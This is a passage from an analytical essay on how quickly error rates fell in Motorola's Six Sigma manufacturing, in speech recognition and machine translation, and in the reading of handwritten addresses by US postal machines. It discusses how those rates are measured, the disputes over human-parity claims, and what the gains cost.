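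The measure can also hide progress. If engineers redesign the radio to use half as many parts, each as likely to be defective as before, they halve the defects per radio but leave the rate per opportunity unchanged. Motorola put a lot of effort into this kind of simplification.

Retellings can easily confuse defects per million opportunities with defects per million products. NIST gives Motorola's target as 3.4 defects per million products, which is far stricter than 3.4 per million opportunities. If each radio had 500 opportunities for a defect, the per-opportunity rate would leave about 1,700 of every million radios with a defect.

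### What Motorola measured

Soldering is the clearest success. *The ECCO System* reports that soldering defects reached as many as 6,000 per million before 1987, then fell to 70 that year and 3.4 by 1990. That is a gain of more than three nines in about four years, although 6,000 was a peak, not an average. Most of the defects came from designs that were hard to manufacture, so teams of designers and production staff could prevent many of them at once. From 1987 Motorola also required designers to allow for twice the normal variation in each process.

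Some offices reported similar gains. A team working on customer invoices cut errors 70-fold in its first year and then had none for 15 months. By the rule of three, confirming 3.4 errors per million would take about 880,000 opportunities without an error.

The company-wide figures are less impressive. In June 1990 Robert Galvin, who had stepped down as Motorola's chairman that January, said that most of its businesses were at 5 to 5.2 sigma (Galvin 1991, *Continuous Renewal at Motorola*). With the usual allowance for drift, that is 233 to 108 defects per million. He expected to reach six sigma "in the course of the next few years". Knight reported in *Motorola* that the company averaged 30 defects per million in January 1995 and that the goal had proved more elusive than it expected. If the two figures are comparable, progress had slowed to one nine every five to eight years.

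*Motorola a tradition of quality*, the company's own account in Quality magazine, reports that by 1999 Motorola had eliminated 99.7% of the defects it found during production. That is a 333-fold improvement since 1987, but the figure doesn't show how many defects were left. If Motorola had started at 6,210 defects per million, it would have reached about 19. It would have reached 3.4 only if it had started at about 1,100.

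| What changed | Period | Improvement | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television defects, after the sale to Matsushita | 18 months from 1974 | 5-fold | 2.1 |
| Motorola's first quality drive | 1981–1986 | 10-fold | 5 |
| Motorola's soldering defects | About 1986–1990 | Up to 1,800-fold | 1.2 |
| All Motorola defects found in production | 1987–1999 | 333-fold | 4.8 |

Even 4.8 years per nine is about six times the pace of airline safety. But this rate is based mostly on defects that workers found in the factory, so it doesn't show how often products failed in customers' hands. Smith's interest in hidden manufacturing flaws, which cause early failures, suggests that factory defects and customers' failures are connected. *The Faces of Six Sigma*, a page on the website of his colleague Mikel Harry, credits Motorola's Bandit pager with a life expectancy of 150 years. Like the 34-year disk,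 the pager was far too new for anyone to have observed this.

### Other manufacturers

Motorola won a national quality award in 1988, which obliged it to explain its methods to other companies. IBM then adopted a similar schedule, aiming for a tenfold cut in defects by the end of 1991, another by 1993 and Six Sigma by the end of 1994. *Setting standards for product quality* (Rifkin, 1991) reports that an IBM circuit board assembly group in Rochester, Minnesota, had already recorded seven defects per million. The computer maker Digital Equipment had cut product defects in its storage division by 60% in a year, a rate of one nine every 2.5 years.

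General Electric set an even more ambitious target. It estimated that it was making about 35,000 defects per million in 1995 and aimed for 3.4 by 2000, which meant adding about four nines in five years. It later credited the program with more than $2 billion in benefits in 1999, but that figure doesn't measure how many defects remained.

Customers' records of the parts they buy are a useful check, because the supplier doesn't do the counting. The statistician Robert Hogg visited companies known for quality in late 1991, and *A Quality Journey* (Hogg and Hogg, 1993) reports that about 200 of every million parts Xerox bought were defective. Xerox claimed to have the best suppliers in the United States, but the best Japanese companies received about half as many bad parts per million. Even 100 per million is 1.5 nines short of 3.4. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because these records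 count bad parts, while the 3.4 figure counts defects per million opportunities. If each part had ten opportunities for a defect, 100 bad parts per million would be only about ten defects per million opportunities.

A manufacturer can also have a low average defect rate and still ship a bad batch. General Motors designed its Saturn division around continuous improvement, but had to recall some of the first cars because suppliers had delivered defective seats and antifreeze.

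### What Motorola said it saved

Motorola (1991) claimed that reducing manufacturing defects had saved $2.2 billion over five years, including more than $700 million in 1991. By 1999 the claimed total had reached $18 billion, so the claimed savings averaged almost $2 billion a year after 1991.

These savings are hard to find in Motorola's profits. In 1991 the claimed saving was larger than the company's pretax profit of $613 million. Net profit fell from 5.4% of sales in 1988 (Motorola, 1989) to 4.0% in 1991, which the company blamed on weak economies in the United States and Europe. Electronics prices also fall quickly, so customers may have received much of the benefit. The savings could still be real if Motorola would have lost money with its old defect rate, but nobody can observe what production would have cost at that rate. The defect counts, despite their faults, are therefore better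 evidence than the savings.

Digital's claim has a similar problem. Its storage division said that the 60% cut in defects had reduced product costs by 25%. If the cost of defects is proportional to their number, defects would originally have made up 42% of product costs. Digital's head of quality put warranty repairs and other such waste at about 25% of sales at most companies, so some of the saving probably came from redesigning products or other changes made at the same time.

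### Does better quality cost less?

The older view, associated with the consultant Joseph Juran's early work, is that a factory should accept some defects, because each improvement saves less than the one before and the cost of prevention rises steeply near perfection. The cheapest defect rate is where the next improvement would cost as much as it saves.

The conclusion holds even if each additional nine costs the same. Suppose a factory makes a million radios a year, 10,000 of them defective, and spends $50 repairing each defective one. The first additional nine saves $450,000 a year, the second $45,000 and the third $4,500. If each costs $100,000 a year, the factory should stop after the first.

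Philip Crosby, a former quality manager at the conglomerate ITT, popularized the opposite view in the 1970s, arguing that quality is free. He thought companies greatly underestimated what defects cost, because they overlooked much of the time spent on inspection, rework and complaints. He therefore argued that preventing a defect would cost less than dealing with it later, all the way down to zero defects.

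Part of the disagreement is about whether prevention is a continuing expense. If the $100,000 in the example pays for a redesign that lasts five years, the second nine saves $225,000 over that time and is worth buying, but the third saves $22,500 and still isn't worth it. Crosby's argument holds for the third nine only if some large cost disappears when defects become very rare.

Such costs do exist. A factory with a few bad radios a day needs people and equipment to repair them, but a factory with a few a month can throw them away. Galvin said that some of Motorola's operations had closed their repair departments and many places no longer had inspection departments. Xerox cut the final testing of a $150,000 copier from 24 hours to eight as its quality improved, and stopped inspecting parts from certified suppliers. These costs should have risen if perfection required ever more inspection.

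Motorola's figures to 1999 support a position between the two. Defects fell by 99.7% and the cost of poor quality per unit fell by 84%, so each nine roughly halved that cost. If every defect had cost the same and there had been no other costs, it would also have fallen by 99.7%. Later nines were worth more than the radio example implies, though each still saved less than the one before. The cost of poor quality usually leaves out spending on prevention, so these figures don't show that total costs fell.

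Motorola spent more than $70 million on training in 1991, a tenth of what it said it saved on defects that year. Engineers' time on redesign would add to that spending, and the company had an obvious interest in estimating its savings high.

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician in the quality movement whose ideas influenced many of these companies, thought slogans like Crosby's "zero defects" usually did more harm than good, according to iSixSigma's *Zero Defects*. Motorola's trainers likewise taught that intelligent people make as many mistakes as anyone else, and that going beyond about four sigma requires changing the process.

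The cost of changing a design depends on when engineers change it. Six Sigma needs no new manufacturing equipment, according to Rifkin, but Richard Buetow, Motorola's director of quality, told him, "You can't take an old product and move it to Six Sigma." The older view therefore fits a product already in production, where most of the design is fixed and each further nine requires finding rarer faults. Crosby's view fits the next model better, because engineers have to design it anyway and can leave out the parts and steps that caused trouble.

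## How quickly did error rates fall in speech recognition and machine translation?

On the best-known test of speech recognition, software that turns speech into text, errors fell tenfold between 1995 and 2021, a pace of 26 years per nine. Developers count errors by comparing the software's output with a transcript typed by people, who also make mistakes. By 2021, about half the errors counted came from the transcript and the scoring rules.

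The usual measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose someone says "please send the report to Ann on Monday" and the software writes "please do send a report to Ann Monday". One word is wrong ("a"), one is missing ("on") and one is inserted ("do"), so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software inserts enough words. It is undefined for a recording of silence, because that would mean dividing by zero.

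Speech recognizers get whole sentences wrong more often than single words. In an evaluation reported by NIST (2000), the best single system had a word error rate of 25.4% and made at least one mistake in 65% of sentences. The sentences averaged 9.6 words, so Lusser's rule would predict mistakes in about 94% of them. The actual rate was lower because errors cluster and many of the sentences are only a word or two long.

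### The record on Switchboard

Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations between strangers about an assigned topic. The early figures below come from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) and from ISIP, a speech research group. The figures for 2000 to 2015 come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The last figure comes from *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021).

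| Date | System | Word error rate | Years per nine since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1994 | Early systems | 67% | |
| April 1995 | Best in the first full evaluation | 43% | About 5 |
| March 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | 14 |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | About 40 |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | About 40 |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 10 |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | 15 |
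| May 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | About 50 |

The results for 2000 and for 2015 onward come from the same set of calls, with 40 speakers and 21,400 words, but the 2004 system was tested on a harder set. A later IBM system made about 1.4 times as many errors on the harder set as on the 2000 set. If the same was true of the 2004 system, its error rate on the 2000 set would have been about 11%. Progress would then have continued at about 18 years per nine until 2004 and slowed to about 80 years per nine for the next decade.

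In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner said that speech recognition accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" and that funding had stopped, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead*. The plateau probably began a few years later than he claimed.

Until about 2010, recognizers compared short slices of sound with statistical profiles of speech sounds (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*). A separate word model, based on how often short runs of words occur in text, helped choose between words that sound alike. Neural networks first replaced the sound profiles and then took over much of the word model's work. Several groups soon reached error rates of 12% to 14% on Switchboard with systems much simpler than IBM's 2004 system.

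Microsoft reached its 5.8% error rate by combining many neural networks. In the system described in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), each sound model produced up to 500 candidate transcripts of an utterance. Neural word models, some reading forward and some backward, re-ranked the candidates, and the systems then voted on each word. The system that reached 5.1%, described in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017), added another type of sound model and a word model that took the rest of the conversation into account.

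### Data, computing and new methods

Training data grew from at most 240 hours of Switchboard calls in the mid-1990s to about 2,000 hours of telephone speech by 2015. Tüske, Saon and colleagues (2020), whose IBM system reached a word error rate of 4.7% on Switchboard, concluded that "nothing is more useful than more data".

But more data of the same kind helped little on this test. When Microsoft trained one network on 2,000 hours of data instead of 300, its error rate fell from 7.7% to 6.6%. If we treat hours of training data like cumulative use in Duane's law, the learning exponent is only 0.08, and adding a nine would take about two trillion times as much data. On CallHome, a test of calls between friends and relatives, the error rate fell from 17.0% to 12.5%, which gives an exponent of 0.16, or about 1.5 million times as much data per nine. These extrapolations are too long to take literally,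 but they suggest that data alone could not have produced the jump after 2015.

Changes in method lowered error rates more than extra training data did. With the same 2,000 hours of recorded speech and the same acoustic model, neural language models cut Microsoft's error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%, and combining systems cut it to 5.8%. In 2015, Saon and his colleagues predicted that machines would match human accuracy within ten years, probably after training data had grown by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft matched IBM's measurement of human accuracy two years later with roughly the same amount of recorded speech.

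Some new ideas helped only a little. At a research workshop in 1996, one team modeled how people vary their pronunciation, another modeled their speaking style, and a third used grammatical structure. By ISIP's figures, each approach added about a hundredth of a nine.

Faster computers let researchers train larger networks and try more designs. Each of Microsoft's sound models would have taken many weeks or months to train on a single graphics processor. Spreading the work over many processors cut this to one to three weeks. In Speech Technology's *IBM Speech Recognition Nears Human Rate*, an IBM research manager said the power of these processors was doubling every year. None of these sources reports the total computing used for each result, so we can't calculate how much computing a nine took.

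### How accurate are people?

Microsoft announced in 2016 that its speech recognition system had reached human parity, because its error rate of 5.8% was slightly lower than the 5.9% the company had measured for professional transcribers. On the 21,400-word test, the difference was about 21 errors.

Microsoft measured human accuracy by including the test in the weekly work of a commercial transcription company, without telling the transcribers. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. IBM then hired Appen to repeat the measurement more carefully. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that three transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech, and a fourth checked their work. The first three had error rates of 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.1%, and IBM used the lowest as its human benchmark.

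The 5.9% error rate is for ordinary commercial transcription, while 5.1% is for the best of three careful experts. Both are reasonable standards, and Microsoft adopted and matched the stricter one in 2017. When the 2016 paper appeared in a journal, its title had become *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and it described 5.9% as a rate for "commercial bulk transcription".

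The dispute mattered far more for CallHome. Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3%, slightly worse than its system's 11.0%, but IBM's best transcriber had an error rate of only 6.8%. Most of the gap between the two human results came from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. IBM's own system had an error rate of 10.3%, and Saon and his colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". Four years later, IBM's system matched its best transcriber's 6.8%.

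The Switchboard test also favors machines. Thirty-six of its 40 speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. A recognizer can learn those voices in advance, while a hired transcriber hears them for the first time.

### Errors in the reference transcript

Errors in transcribing conversation can only be measured against another human transcript, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out. Nobody had a perfect transcript to compare against when professionals were found to get 5.9% of words wrong, a problem that a reader of Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) raised. Speech read aloud is easier to score because researchers know the script and only need to check that the speaker followed it.

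If 2% of the words in a reference transcript are wrong, a perfect recognizer would score an error rate of about 2%, because the test counts every disagreement with the transcript as an error. A recognizer with a true error rate of 0.1% would score about 2.1%, and one with 0.01% would score about 2.01%, so adding a whole nine of reliability would lower the score by only about 0.09 percentage points. A recognizer could score below 2% only by making the same mistakes as the transcriber.

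The limit depends on the kind of speech. Lippmann put errors in reference transcripts at less than 0.009% for spoken digits, less than 0.4% for newspaper sentences read aloud and less than 4% for telephone conversations. A digit test could therefore measure about four nines, but a conversation test only about 1.4. Careful retranscription raises the limit. One project reportedly cut errors in Switchboard's transcripts from about 10% to 2%, although *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) compared some of the old and new transcripts and found that they differed by only 5%.

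Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to correct the test's reference transcript. The linguist could consult four commercial human transcripts but no machine output. Most corrections restored contractions, because a program had expanded all of them, changing "I'm" to "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said. With the new transcript and fairer scoring rules, the error rate of IBM's 2021 system dropped from 4.63% to 2.30%, although the recognizer hadn't changed. (The original paper reported 4.3%.) The drop is a gain of 0.3 of a nine, equal to about eight years of progress at the average pace.

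The correction also changed the comparison with people. The two better commercial human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% on the corrected test, about twice the rate of IBM's research system. Microsoft's commercial automated service had an error rate of 4.5% and cost 3.3 cents a minute, compared with $1.25 or more for the human services.

### Harder speech

Speech researchers have repeatedly moved to a harder task after nearly solving the old one. In the late 1980s, many worked on a test called Resource Management, in which people read out queries to a naval database using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Error rates fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years, a rate of 5.4 years per nine. Researchers then took up newspaper articles read aloud, and after that Switchboard. In the summer of 1996, according to *Learning string edit distance*, the same technology had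 an error rate below 5% on read speech and above 45% on Switchboard. Reliability was therefore about one nine lower on the new task, much as chip yields drop with each new manufacturing process.

Conversation is hard for speech recognizers partly because of how people talk without a script. In one experiment Lippmann describes, people held a conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. The recognizer got 52.6% of the words wrong in the original conversation and 28.8% when they read it aloud.

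Microsoft calls human parity "a moving target" in *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, because researchers keep adding harder conditions, such as meetings and distant microphones. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares systems on English recordings, including meetings, audiobooks and company earnings calls. As of March 27, 2026, the best average word error rate was 5.42% on clips of up to 30 seconds and 7.32% on longer recordings. The ten best systems on short clips differed by no more than 0.05 nines. These averages are close to Microsoft's Switchboard results of 2016 and 2017, but they cover far more kinds of speech, and the leaderboard's scoring ignores fillers such as "um".

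An average error rate can hide large differences between kinds of speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, a widely used free recognizer. Its error rate was 3.5% on English audiobooks, 34.5% on speech mixed with noise and 31.8% on Malaysian speech, in which people often switch between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil within a sentence. The difference between audiobooks and Malaysian speech is almost a full nine, about as much as Switchboard recognizers gained in 26 years.

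The first version of Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, according to Sonix's *Automatic speech recognition*, or about 340 times as much as Microsoft used for Switchboard. Much of the additional audio went toward covering nearly 100 languages rather than adding nines of reliability in English.

Training a system on one kind of speech can also make it worse at others, even if it still does well on an English test. A version of Whisper retrained on Malay still had an error rate of 3.5% on English audiobooks. But on a typical language among the 58 that Zolkepli tested, it made more than 100 errors per 100 characters, compared with 7.5 for Whisper large-v3.

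### Words nobody said

Recent recognizers can also produce fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. Whisper contains a language model that predicts likely text from the sound. When the sound contains little usable information, the model may produce plausible text anyway, such as "thank you for watching".

The word error rate is a poor measure of how often a system produces words when nobody is speaking, because tests seldom include recordings without speech. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of quiet background noise, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other sounds. For the same model, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 87% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*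 (2026) cites 40%. The rate depends on which sounds are tested and whether a lone full stop counts as text. Zolkepli also ran Whisper without the filters many companies use to skip silent passages.

Newer systems have the problem too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other recognizers on recordings of noise and found that they produced text for 25% to 36% of the recordings.

Mistakes like these are especially dangerous in medicine, where a reader may have no recording to check. In a study that Zolkepli summarizes, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who paused longer, as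 people with aphasia often do.

Developers can easily reduce inventions by making a recognizer less likely to output words at all, but it can then miss real speech. One retrained version of Whisper produced words for only 16.7% of the quiet recordings, but it caught just 41% of real phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. To address this, Zolkepli trained the model on recordings without speech together with recordings of the commonly invented phrases being spoken. The best resulting model cut inventions on the quiet recordings from 26 of 42 to one and raised the share of real phrases caught to 83%, but it still produced words for almost half of the noisier recordings without speech. Developers could also have the software pass doubtful recordings to a person, as postal machines do with addresses they can't read.

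### Machine translation

Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many correct translations. The usual automatic score, BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002, measures how many words and short phrases in a translation also appear in human reference translations. It isn't an error rate, so a rise in BLEU can't be converted into nines. A score of 0.30 doesn't mean that 70% of the words are wrong, since a good translator may have chosen different words from the references. In the original paper, a human translator scored about 0.35 against four reference translations and about 0.26 against two.

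Error counts by professional translators are more informative. Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professionals mark every error in Chinese-to-English news translations, usually giving five points for a major error and one for a minor error. Two human translations averaged about 3.4 and 3.6 points per segment, usually a sentence, while the best machine translation averaged about 5.0, a gap of less than 0.2 of a nine. Researchers have collected such counts for only a few years, on texts that change each year, so the counts don't yet give a reliable estimate of how many years each nine takes.

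Microsoft had already claimed parity on this task in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018). Bilingual raters scored sentences one at a time, and the scores for Microsoft's system and for professional translators did not differ significantly.

Two groups soon challenged the result. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators whole articles as well as single sentences. The translators preferred the human translation more strongly when they saw whole articles, where they could notice, for example, that a name changed from one paragraph to the next. Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and that such translations are often simpler than text first written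 in Chinese. On sentences first written in Chinese, human translations did better than machine translations.

As in the speech dispute, the conclusion depended on how carefully people did the work and which material they used. But Microsoft's translation critics changed the judges and the text, while IBM had changed the human benchmark for speech.

The Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main annual competition, has since moved toward harder material. It subtitled its 2024 findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet" and its 2025 findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

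## How did postal machines come to read nearly all handwritten addresses?

A speech recognizer usually returns some text even when the sound is unclear, but a machine that reads addresses can pass a hard envelope to a person. The US Postal Service (USPS) relied on this from the start. In early 1997 its machines read only about 2% of handwritten addresses. People read the rest, so the mail still arrived. By 2013 the machines read nearly 98%. This mainly made sorting cheaper, and it is harder to tell whether it made delivery more reliable.

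### Reads and errors

The read rate is the share of addresses that the machine decides, and the error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong. The machine gives each answer a confidence score, and any envelope below a chosen threshold goes to a person. Suppose 1,000 handwritten envelopes fall into four groups:

| Confidence | Envelopes | Wrong answers | Read rate with the threshold here | Error rate with the threshold here |
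|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 500 | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| High | 200 | 4 | 70% | 0.7% |
| Medium | 150 | 15 | 85% | 2.4% |
| Low | 150 | 75 | 100% | 9.5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium raises the read rate from 70% to 85% without making the machine any better at reading. It also more than triples the error rate. The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If correcting a misdirected letter costs 50 cents and having a person read an address costs 4 cents, the post office should use the machine's answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 8%. It should therefore accept the high group, where 2% of answers are wrong, and reject the medium group, where 10% are.

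A read rate means little without a limit on errors, because the same software can score higher if it is allowed more mistakes. USPS's *Additional Remote Computer Read (RCR) Decision Analysis Requests*, a set of investment proposals from 1991 to 1995, allowed errors in at most 2% of five-digit ZIP codes (the American postcode) and 4% of the digits that follow. In a test in the late 1990s, the handwriting system AddressScript gave an answer for 64% of 50,000 envelopes within the permitted error rate.

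The error rate takes much more work to measure than the number of envelopes a machine assigns a code to, because people have to work out the correct code for each envelope to find the mistakes. In *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju proposed a test with a million handwritten envelopes from at least 120 sites, of which people would check a random 100,000. Two people could code the same envelope, with a third settling any disagreement. To save time, checkers could also start from the machine's answer and correct it if necessary. That probably makes the machine look slightly better than it is, because a checker may accept a plausible wrong answer.

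### The record since 1997

Brian Tanton of Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, wrote in Mailing Systems Technology that the machines read 2% of handwritten addresses in 1995, while Mayer, in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*, gives the same figure for 1997. Both can be right, because most sites did not get the new handwriting software until later in 1997. USPS tested that software at 20 sites in late 1996, and by February 1997 it was running in 34 cities, where it read 10% to 14% of handwritten addresses, according to the Associated Press' *Computers Try to Read Handwriting*.

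*Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system* (Saldarini, 1999) also conflicts with other sources. It quotes a supplier as saying the technology was accurate 30% to 40% of the time. This must be a read rate, since a machine that misdirected most letters would be useless. Tanton puts the rate at 52% by 1998, and a USPS manager told Mayer in July 1999 that it was about 53%. The supplier may have been giving an average for the first year of national use.

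The table's figures for 1997 and about 2006 come from Tanton, those for 1999 from Mayer, and those for 2003 from *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003), a USPS engineering paper. The 2013 figure comes from a New York Times report quoted in Hot Air's *Where mail with illegible addresses goes to be read* (2013), and the latest comes from USPS's *Postal Facts*.

| Date | Handwritten addresses read | Rejected | Points gained per year | Years per nine since the previous row |
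|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1997 | 2% | 98% | | |
| End of 1997 | 23% | 77% | 25 | 8 |
| July 1999 | 53% | 47% | 19 | 7 |
| March 2003 | 80% | 20% | 7 | 10 |
| About 2006 | 89% | 11% | 3 | 11 |
| May 2013 | 98% | 2% | 1 | 10 |
| 2024 | 98% | 2% | 0 | No change |

The first tenfold cut in the reject rate, from 98% to just under 10%, took about ten years. By 2013 the machines were about 70% of the way to a second tenfold cut on a logarithmic scale, but according to the published figures they still had not completed it in 2024, about 17 years after it began. Their gains in percentage points slowed sharply from 1999, but they kept adding nines at a fairly steady pace until 2013.

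The plateau since then may not be real. USPS gave the same figures in 2024 as in 2013, nearly 98% for handwritten addresses and 99.5% for printed ones, so perhaps nobody had updated them. The number of images that people had to read fell by half between 2021 and 2024, much faster than mail volume did.

However, 98% may be too high. A USPS manager in Salt Lake City told CBS News that about 75,000 of the 3 million letters his machines handle each day need a human reader, according to Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*. That is 2.5%, which is higher than the official reject rate for either kind of address, so no mix of the two could produce it. The manager may have been rounding, or the official rate may count some letters as read when a person has to supply part of the code. Such definitions can change the reported rate a lot. Prototypes in 1991 could find the five-digit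 ZIP code on more than 35% of handwritten envelopes, years before USPS reported a read rate of 2%.

### How a machine reads bad handwriting

The machine has to turn an address into an 11-digit code made up of the ZIP code, four digits for part of a carrier's route and usually the last two digits of the street number. A printer sprays the code on the envelope as a barcode, so cheaper machines can sort the letter at every later stage without reading the address again.

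The Associated Press described how the 1997 software read an address in about half a second. It first located the address among the stamps, logos and postmarks, a problem that had taken more than five years of research. It then read the ZIP code, which also gave the city and state. Next it read the street number, because digits are easier to read than names, and looked up every address in that ZIP code with that number. Finally, it traced the upstrokes and downstrokes of the street name, estimated the number of letters, and looked for the best match on the list. If two streets matched about equally well, the image went to a person.

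The directory makes the task much easier. If a machine read each letter of "Saddle Notch" correctly 90% of the time, Lusser's rule implies that it would get all 11 letters right only 31% of the time. But if only a dozen streets in the ZIP code have the house number on the envelope, the machine just has to tell Saddle Notch Drive from the others, and a few legible letters may be enough.

The directory can also reveal mistakes. In a demonstration for the Associated Press, the software read the 7 in Loveland's ZIP code, 80537, as a 2. If the wrong ZIP code contains no street like Saddle Notch Drive, the machine can try another reading or reject the letter.

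Lockheed Martin combined handwriting software from the State University of New York at Buffalo and from Parascript, the maker of AddressScript. Independent recognizers provide redundancy, because one may read an envelope that another can't, or confirm an answer too doubtful to accept alone. USPS also used its machines in sequence. A fast reader tried each printed address first, and those it rejected went to the remote computer reader, which had more time and used different methods.

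Many of the remaining failures have little to do with handwriting. In *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, Srihari and Setlur give the example of a letter to 123 Main Street in a town that has both a 123 Main Street North and a 123 Main Street South. Even a machine that read the address perfectly couldn't determine which was right. USPS planned to test a commercial database that included residents' names, so that a machine could choose the house where the addressee lived. In other cases the sender had left out part of the address, or the letter had slipped out of line with the envelope's window.

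For bulk mail, USPS avoided the reading problem altogether by giving large mailers a discount for printing the barcode themselves.

### The people behind the machines

When a machine rejects a letter, it sends a picture of the envelope to a remote encoding center and prints an identification code on the back of the letter. At the center, an operator called a keyer types in enough of the address for a computer to find the full code. A sorting machine later matches the result to the letter and prints the barcode. Keyers often need only a few keystrokes, because the computer passes on whatever it could read.

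| | Centers | Staff | Images a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, late 1990s | 55 | 32,000 | 24 billion |
| 2003 | 20 | 11,000 | 6 billion |
| 2024 | 1 | Over 730 | 0.8 billion |

The center in Salt Lake City has been the only one left since 2014. USPS (2024) reports that it works around the clock and receives about 2.3 million images a day, down from the 4.7 million that NALC, the letter carriers' union, reported for 2021. Each keyer handles about 900 images an hour, according to Postal Times, so the daily load takes about 320 eight-hour shifts. These counts are only a rough measure of progress in reading handwriting, because they also include printed addresses, parcels and forwarded mail.

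The center's work has become harder as the machines have improved. Its manager told the New York Times, "We get the worst of the worst." The staff also tag images for use in artificial intelligence, which may help machines read similar envelopes later.

Keyers make a reliable service possible even when the machine can read very little, but they can't correct errors on letters they never see. Suppose a machine reads 98% of addresses and gets 1% of those wrong, while keyers read the 2% it rejects and get 2% of those wrong. Out of a million letters, the machine misdirects 9,800 and the keyers 400. Halving the reject rate would leave the total almost unchanged, while halving the machine's error rate would cut it by almost half. The 1.7 nines that USPS gained in its reject rate therefore don't measure the drop in misdirected mail. A 2001 upgrade was supposed to cut errors by up to 50%, or 0.3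 of a nine.

USPS understood this risk early. It noted in its 1992 proposal that keyers could catch most of the computer's mistakes, and that a system without keyers would lack this check.

### Did the last points cost more than the first?

In a 2001 press release, USPS said sorting 1,000 letters cost more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine. Its 1994 plan expected keyers to cost $18.67 an hour in 1997 and read 587 images an hour, or about $32 per thousand. Adding $5 for machine sorting gives about $37, so sending unread letters to keyers was cheaper than sorting them by hand.

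The savings that USPS and its suppliers claimed look plausible. Saldarini's supplier said that handwriting software saved at least $90 million in its first year. The Associated Press put handwritten mail at 8 billion pieces a year, and reading 35% of that at 3.2 cents a letter would save about $90 million. The 2001 upgrade was meant to raise the overall read rate for letters by eight percentage points and save $92.5 million a year. If the system handled 33 billion letters a year, as USPS had projected in 1995, it would read 2.6 billion more letters and save about $84 million.

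USPS tied suppliers' pay to these gains. Its engineers set a dollar value on each improvement in the read rate and each reduction in errors, and paid only after the supplier had demonstrated the improvement and put it into use. Paying for both was important because a supplier paid only for reads could have lowered the confidence threshold and collected money for misdirected mail.

The cost per percentage point seems to have changed little at first. In 1994 USPS expected to pay $9.4 million for 29 readers that would fully resolve about 15% of the images they received. At the same price per machine, equipping all 249 planned sites would have cost $81 million, or about $5 million per point. The 1999 contract to raise the handwriting rate from 53% to 80% was worth up to $153.8 million, or less than $6 million per point, and it also covered better reading of printed addresses. Because those later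 points removed a larger share of the remaining rejects, the cost per nine fell from about $1.1 billion to $400 million. The comparison is rough because the 1994 figure leaves out development and covers printed and handwritten addresses together, while the 1999 contract upgraded machines that USPS already owned.

The cost of each percentage point gained after 2003 is harder to establish because USPS, to protect its negotiations, had stopped disclosing what it paid. If it spent the same amount each year, a percentage point gained between 2006 and 2013 cost more than 15 times as much as one gained in the late 1990s, while each nine cost only slightly more. That would roughly fit Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work.

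The savings from each added nine, however, fell steeply. At the peak, keying 24 billion images at 3.2 cents each would have cost about $760 million a year, so a tenfold cut in the number keyed would have saved almost $700 million. At 900 images an hour and an assumed labor cost of $40 an hour, keying the 2024 workload costs about $37 million, so another tenfold cut would save at most $34 million a year.

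## When does redundancy add nines more cheaply than better parts?

Redundancy means spare or duplicate parts that take over, or vote, when one fails, like the two handwriting programs USPS combined. It can add nines without improving the parts themselves.

### What a second unit buys

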